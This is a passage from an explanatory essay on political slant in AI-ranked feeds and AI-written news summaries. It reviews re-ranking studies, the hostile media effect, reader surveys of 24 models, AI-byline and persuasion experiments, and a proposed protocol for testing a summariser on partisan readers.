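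One instruction was only to match the videos well to the person's viewing history, with no mention of politics. To measure the political effect, the researchers calculated how often a video that shared the history's political leaning ranked above one that didn't. This happened 50% of the time in YouTube's own order, the same as in a random order. After re-ranking, it happened 59% to 71% of the time, depending on the model, and the entropy of the top ten fell. Two of the three models also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list for people who had already watched such material.

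Ranking by text similarity, without a language model, raised the figure to 69%, so the narrowing doesn't happen only with language models. A system that matches words will also match politics when people with the same politics use the same words.

A second instruction was to show a wider range of topics and views and to demote conspiratorial and extreme videos. This undid the narrowing, and the model ranked problematic videos lower than YouTube did. But the political range was not measurably wider than YouTube's, and most of the gain in relevance disappeared. For developers, such an instruction is more useful as a safeguard when a language model already ranks the news than as a reason to start using one.

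The main results come from people who watched mostly right-leaning videos, because the data contained too few left-leaning viewing histories for reliable estimates. GPT-4o-mini assigned the political and other labels. Humans agreed with it on only 62% of the videos it flagged as conspiratorial or extreme.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

All of these studies measured lists rather than people. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) re-ranked the feeds of real users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Science published the experiment in November 2025.

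The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of them counted as hostile. The extension changed nothing for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

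Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.11 degrees warmer, and seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder. According to Piccardi and colleagues, each change is about as large as the shift in American attitudes over three years. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The effects did not differ measurably between Democrats and Republicans, and changing the number of hostile posts had no significant effect on how often people liked or reposted. About three quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience.

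The experiment is good evidence that the order of a feed can change how people feel about their political opponents, but it doesn't show that a politically balanced selection of news would do the same. The extension sorted posts by hostility, not by political side, so a feed without hostile posts could still come entirely from the left or the right. The researchers did not measure what participants knew about current events or whether they found the news fair. They tested only the website version of X and surveyed people the day after the experiment ended.

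A news service could use the method to rank hostile commentary lower. It would have to treat news reports differently, because an accurate article about a politician's call for violence contains the same hostile words as a post that supports it.

### Choosing sources for an AI answer

An AI answer usually draws on only a few articles, so the ranking matters even more than in a feed, where readers can keep scrolling. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot, "Will the citizenship question ruin the census?" This wording resembles that of people who oppose the citizenship question, so a search by text similarity may return mainly their articles. Ghasemian and colleagues found a comparable effect among videos on the same topic, where similarity to a partisan history moved videos from that side up the list.

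The system should therefore begin with several searches, including one for the government's reasons and one for research on response rates. It should then count each reprinted article once and remove unreliable articles before considering political viewpoints. MMR with stance labels could then pick about five of the remaining articles. If the remaining articles all take one side, the system could look for a primary document, such as the government's announcement, or tell the reader what it failed to find.

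Stance labels suit the dispute over values, but the factual part of the answer, such as the effect on response rates, should rest on the best studies. A developer could also compare articles by the facts they report, so that MMR favours articles that add new facts. This would address informational bias more directly, because two articles that oppose the question can report quite different facts.

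A chatbot should also leave the user's political history out of the ranking. Past clicks may help a news site guess which subjects a reader likes, but they don't help determine what happened. None of these ranking studies tested whether an answer written from re-ranked sources was less slanted.

### Unreliable outlets, uninterested readers and the target mix

A system that rewards differences in viewpoint can promote unreliable sources. In the census example, article D rose from fourth place to second because of its stance, and it would have risen just as far if its claims had been false. In Bhadani and colleagues' data, the least reliable sites were concentrated among those with mostly Republican audiences, so an equal quota for left and right outlets could admit more unreliable sites from the right. Checking reliability first reduces this problem but can leave few articles on one side,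 as it can with training data.

Readers may also ignore what a diverse ranking shows them. Bhadani and colleagues had no data on whether people would have liked their recommendations, and Piccardi and colleagues removed hostile posts instead of adding opposing views. Of the earlier field experiments that did show people more from the other side, one reduced polarisation and another increased it. This problem matters less for AI answers, because the model reads all the selected articles and the user doesn't have to click on any. It is a serious problem for a feed that measures diversity by what it displays, because readers learn nothing from articles they don't open.

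Somebody also has to choose the target mix. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020), which proposed the five measures that RADio builds on, asks how much diversity is "enough", which no formula can determine. Li and colleagues' 15% for government parties and 15% for the opposition would suit a country with two blocs, but could leave a small party with almost no coverage. MMR needs no quotas, but somebody still has to set λ and decide which stances count as different. Ranking by predicted clicks also produces a mix, which depends on readers' habits. If editors set a target and publish it, readers and parties can object to a specific number.

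## Testing the finished system on readers

A system can meet its target for sources, pass a paired-prompt test and still produce articles that readers find unfair. It can also produce articles that readers like but that mislead them. Automatic scores can't rule out either outcome, because they come from judge models, classifiers and word lists. Judge models may agree with one another, as they did in Anthropic's test, but models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans, according to *AI's Political Architecture*, a Free Systems essay by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall. A developer therefore has to ask readers too, and interpret their answers carefully.

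### The hostile media effect

In September 1982, militiamen killed civilians in the Sabra and Chatilla refugee camps in Beirut, and American television examined how far Israel was responsible. For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 36 minutes of this coverage to 144 Stanford students. Of these, 68 called themselves pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab and 49 neutral or mixed. The students rated the programmes from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair.

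The pro-Israeli students rated the programmes 2.9 on average and the pro-Arab students 6.7, so each side thought the same programmes favoured the other. Researchers call this the hostile media effect.

Vallone and colleagues found two causes of partisans' disagreement about whether coverage is fair. First, partisans apply different standards. Someone who thinks the evidence overwhelmingly supports one side will find an even split unfair. Second, they notice or remember different content. Pro-Arab students thought 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16% and 57%. The two groups still disagreed about fairness after the researchers adjusted for these differences, so both causes seem to matter.

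Using better-informed raters doesn't solve the problem. Among partisans, those who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias against their side, perhaps because they could think of more facts that the programmes had left out. The effect also depends on how much people care. In earlier pilot studies, supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan rated articles about the 1980 election after it was over, and they didn't generally see the articles as biased against their side. Few of them had strong feelings about either candidate. A test that uses only stories that raters don't care about could therefore make almost any system look fair.

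A rule requiring both sides to approve would have rejected the Beirut coverage, whether or not it was fair. A report can also lean moderately one way and still annoy both sides, so the popular rule that complaints from both sides prove fairness is no better.

Averaging the ratings doesn't help either. The midpoint between the two groups' ratings of 2.9 and 6.7 is 4.8, which is close to fair, but neither group thought the coverage was fair. If each of the 95 partisans counts equally, the average falls to 4.0, only because more of them were pro-Israeli. The neutral students' rating was 3.8, but the better-informed among them rated the coverage about midway between the two sides, so a developer can't simply treat neutral readers' ratings as correct.

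### Americans rate 24 models

Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes how Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall used readers' ratings to compare language models. They collected answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, removed the models' names, and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs for partisan slant, producing 180,126 evaluations.

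Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw a left lean in nearly all the models' answers on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, and Republicans thought it was stronger. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived lean, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second largest. The average perceived leans of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

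The most convincing part of the result is that Democrats and Republicans both saw a left lean. The hostile media effect could explain why Republicans saw a stronger one, but it would make Democrats see a lean to the right, so it can't be the whole explanation.

The questions called for positions on contested issues, so the ratings provide little evidence about news summaries. One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from Alibaba replied that abolishing it "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable", and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Users saw this answer as left-leaning.

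The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. People then saw less slant, rated the answers as better and said they were more likely to consider using the model. Polarization Research Lab reports that perceived slant fell most among Republicans. A Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments from both sides. But neutral answers in general also used more words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful", which a model can add without supplying any missing arguments. Ratings of slant alone don't show whether readers were responding to the arguments or the wording.

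Hall acknowledges that an answer can seem neutral and still be wrong. According to Free Systems, when Google's Gemini was asked in February 2024 whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, it said that was up to each individual to decide. Developers who train a model only to seem neutral risk getting more answers like this.

When the researchers repeated the survey with models available in late summer 2025, xAI's Grok had replaced OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant highest in quality, above answers that favoured their own party. This is some evidence against Kathleen Hall Jamieson's view that people who ask for unbiased news want news that matches their biases, but people may not choose what to read the same way they rate answers in a survey.

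### What an AI byline changes

Readers may judge an article differently if they think a machine wrote it. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) reports two American experiments, with 408 and 789 people. Everyone read the same article on gun regulation, which gave three arguments for and three against. The byline named a human journalist, an AI system called JAMIE, or both.

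People rated the author as less biased when the byline named only the AI, by 0.53 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. The joint byline had no overall effect. The AI byline made no difference to people who already liked AI. The researchers suggest that the others had expected less of a machine and were pleasantly surprised. If so, the effect may have shrunk since the experiments took place in autumn 2022, because few readers would now be surprised that AI can write a competent article. The researchers also excluded about a fifth of the participants, mostly for failing to identify the author correctly, so the effect could be smaller among inattentive readers.

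Less perceived bias doesn't necessarily mean more trust. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* found that people trusted human journalists more than AI ones but thought the AI ones were less biased. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label on articles about public policy made people think they were less accurate but had few other effects.

*When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (Licenji and Hoxha, 2026) reviewed 47 studies of how AI authorship and labels affect trust in news and its credibility. Most comparisons found no difference between AI and human authorship, or found one only under certain conditions, such as for some topics. No study showed a clear gain in trust from AI authorship, and several showed a loss. Most of the studies used a single article, so they don't show how people react after months of reading AI-written news.

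European experiments have had similar results. Song, Suau and Santos Silva (2025), in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, had 1,601 people in Spain and Britain rate fake news items. Readers' political ideology affected how much they trusted an item, but whether a person or ChatGPT had written it made no significant difference. In *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, people in 27 European countries judged 47% of AI-written headlines to be mostly or completely real, compared with 44% of human-written ones.

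An AI byline also doesn't seem to persuade partisans to read more widely. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) found considerable resistance to AI-attributed news on both divisive and less divisive issues, regardless of people's attitudes to AI. Perceived quality may not explain this resistance. Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 599 people in Switzerland and reported their conclusion in the paper's title, *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality*.

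### What slant does to opinions

Slant can also change what people decide. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Each person talked to a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had told to be liberal, conservative or neutral, and didn't know which version it was.

In one task, participants played a mayor who divides money among four services. They submitted a plan, discussed it with the model and revised it. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, when the model's politics opposed the participant's.

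| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Only the change in the bottom right cell was too small to distinguish from zero.

In the other task, people discussed obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which conservatives tend to support, and the Lacey Act of 1900, which liberals tend to support. Compared with the neutral model, the conservative model reduced support for the liberal topics in both parties, and the liberal model reduced support for the conservative ones. The neutral model had already made both parties more favourable to the liberal topics, and the liberal model did not increase this effect. The neutral model took no position on 76% of the Political Compass propositions, so a model can avoid stating opinions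 and still shift its users' views in one direction.

All three versions used much the same persuasion techniques but differed in emphasis. The conservative model's replies emphasised citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal model's emphasised a fairer society. This resembles informational bias. Only 54% of those who talked to a partisan model recognised that it was biased.

Recognising the bias did not significantly reduce its effect, though the study may have been too small to detect a difference, and people who notice bias may differ from those who don't. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this more directly. In that study, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when a short message told participants that it was biased against their party.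 A reputation for political bias can therefore make a system worse at correcting people's misconceptions, even when its answers are right.

Labeling a message as AI-written probably does little to reduce its influence on readers. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages about public policies moved the views of 1,601 Americans by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The effect did not differ significantly between people told that an AI model wrote the message, people told that a human expert wrote it, and people shown no label, although 92% of those who saw a label believed it.

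Fisher and colleagues used an old model with openly partisan instructions and measured opinions immediately afterwards. Their results show that slant can influence people, but not how much a typical news summary influences them. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), which is not a replication but a related study, is about models' lean towards Joe Biden before the 2024 election. It reports that the models affected voters' choices, but does not establish why.

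### A test protocol

A developer could test a news summariser on readers in seven steps:

1. Choose several dozen recent events on different topics, including some that make people angry. Include praise and criticism of each party, since Xia and colleagues found that browsers toned down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them.
2. Prepare four versions of each event: the system's summary, a news agency report of similar length, and two versions that an editor has deliberately slanted, one to the left and one to the right.
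3. Recruit similar numbers of people from several political groups, including independents and people whose views don't fit either party.
4. Give each person one version of an event at random, and hide who wrote it and which outlets it draws on.
5. Ask separate questions about accuracy, omissions and tone, as well as which side the text favours.
6. Compare the system's summary with the agency report, for each group and each topic, against a margin set before the test.
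7. Repeat the test after every model update.

The deliberately slanted versions are included to check that the test can detect slant. If readers can't tell them from the agency report, a good score for the system isn't evidence that it is unbiased.

Readers are poor judges of omissions because they can't notice the absence of a fact they have never heard of. After readers first rate a summary, the developer should show them a list of the main facts from all the source articles and ask which ones the summary needed. Fact-checkers should decide whether the summary is accurate, since readers' answers show only whether it seems accurate. It would also help to ask readers their opinion of the policy before and after they read the summary, since almost half of the people in Fisher and colleagues' partisan conversations failed to recognise the slant.

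Hiding the author from readers separates their reactions to the text from their reactions to AI. If the published article will carry an AI label, the developer should also run a smaller test with the label shown.

A small test can easily find "no significant difference" between a slanted text and a fair one, so a stricter rule requires the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference to fall inside the margin. Suppose the margin is 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and one group rates the summary 0.2 points further left than the agency report. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4, as in the gun-regulation experiments, and 200 people in the group read each version, the interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.47 and the summary passes. With 50 readers per version, it runs from −0.35 to 0.75 and the result is inconclusive. These calculations assume that ratings are independent. The number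 of events also matters, because even many ratings of a few stories provide little evidence about other stories.

No formula gives the right margin, but the slanted versions provide a reference. If an editor's mild slant moves ratings by 1 point, a margin of 0.5 points allows a shift half as large.

Hall told Harrison that surveys as large as his are too expensive to run regularly. He suggested asking small groups of users from time to time and training AI models on their answers, though he said that AI can't yet predict users' perceptions accurately. A developer who repeats the test could include some of the same agency reports in every round. If the ratings of those reports change, it is because the readers have changed rather than the model.

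### A neutral average with two unhappy groups

Suppose equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans rate four texts about the census citizenship question on a scale from −3 (strongly favours the left) to +3 (strongly favours the right). The margin is 0.5, and there are enough readers that sampling error is negligible.

| Text | Democrats | Republicans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency report | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
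| Summary A | +1.6 | −1.6 | 0 |
| Summary B | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.05 |
| Summary C | −0.4 | −1.2 | −0.80 |

Summary A has a perfect average, but each group thinks it clearly favours the other side. Democrats rate it 1.2 points further right than the agency report and Republicans rate it 1.2 points further left, so it fails in both groups. Summary B differs from the agency report by only 0.1 and 0.2 points, so it passes, even though neither group rates it exactly neutral. Both groups rate Summary C 0.8 points further left than the agency report, and this agreement is a stronger sign of real slant than a complaint from one side.

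The separate questions can show what is wrong with A. Democrats might object that it leaves out the estimate of how many households the question would deter. Republicans might object that it says officials "admitted" their reasons when they had only stated them. Both complaints could be correct, and an editor would then need to fix both faults even though they cancel out in the average.

If the agency report had scored +1.5 and −1.5 instead, A would have passed, and the anger would probably come from the subject. The editor should still check the complaints, because the agency report could share A's faults.

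Averages across topics can mislead in the same way. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* compared 31 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and found that the models' overall lean was small because their extreme views on different topics offset each other. The developer should therefore require the system to pass on each topic. With many topics and groups, a few will fail by chance, so the developer should retest any failed topic with new readers and new stories before changing the model.

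Some low ratings should not lead to a change. Republicans might mark a summary down for including a well-supported estimate of how many households won't respond, and Democrats might mark it down for reporting a good reason to ask about citizenship, but the summary needs both.
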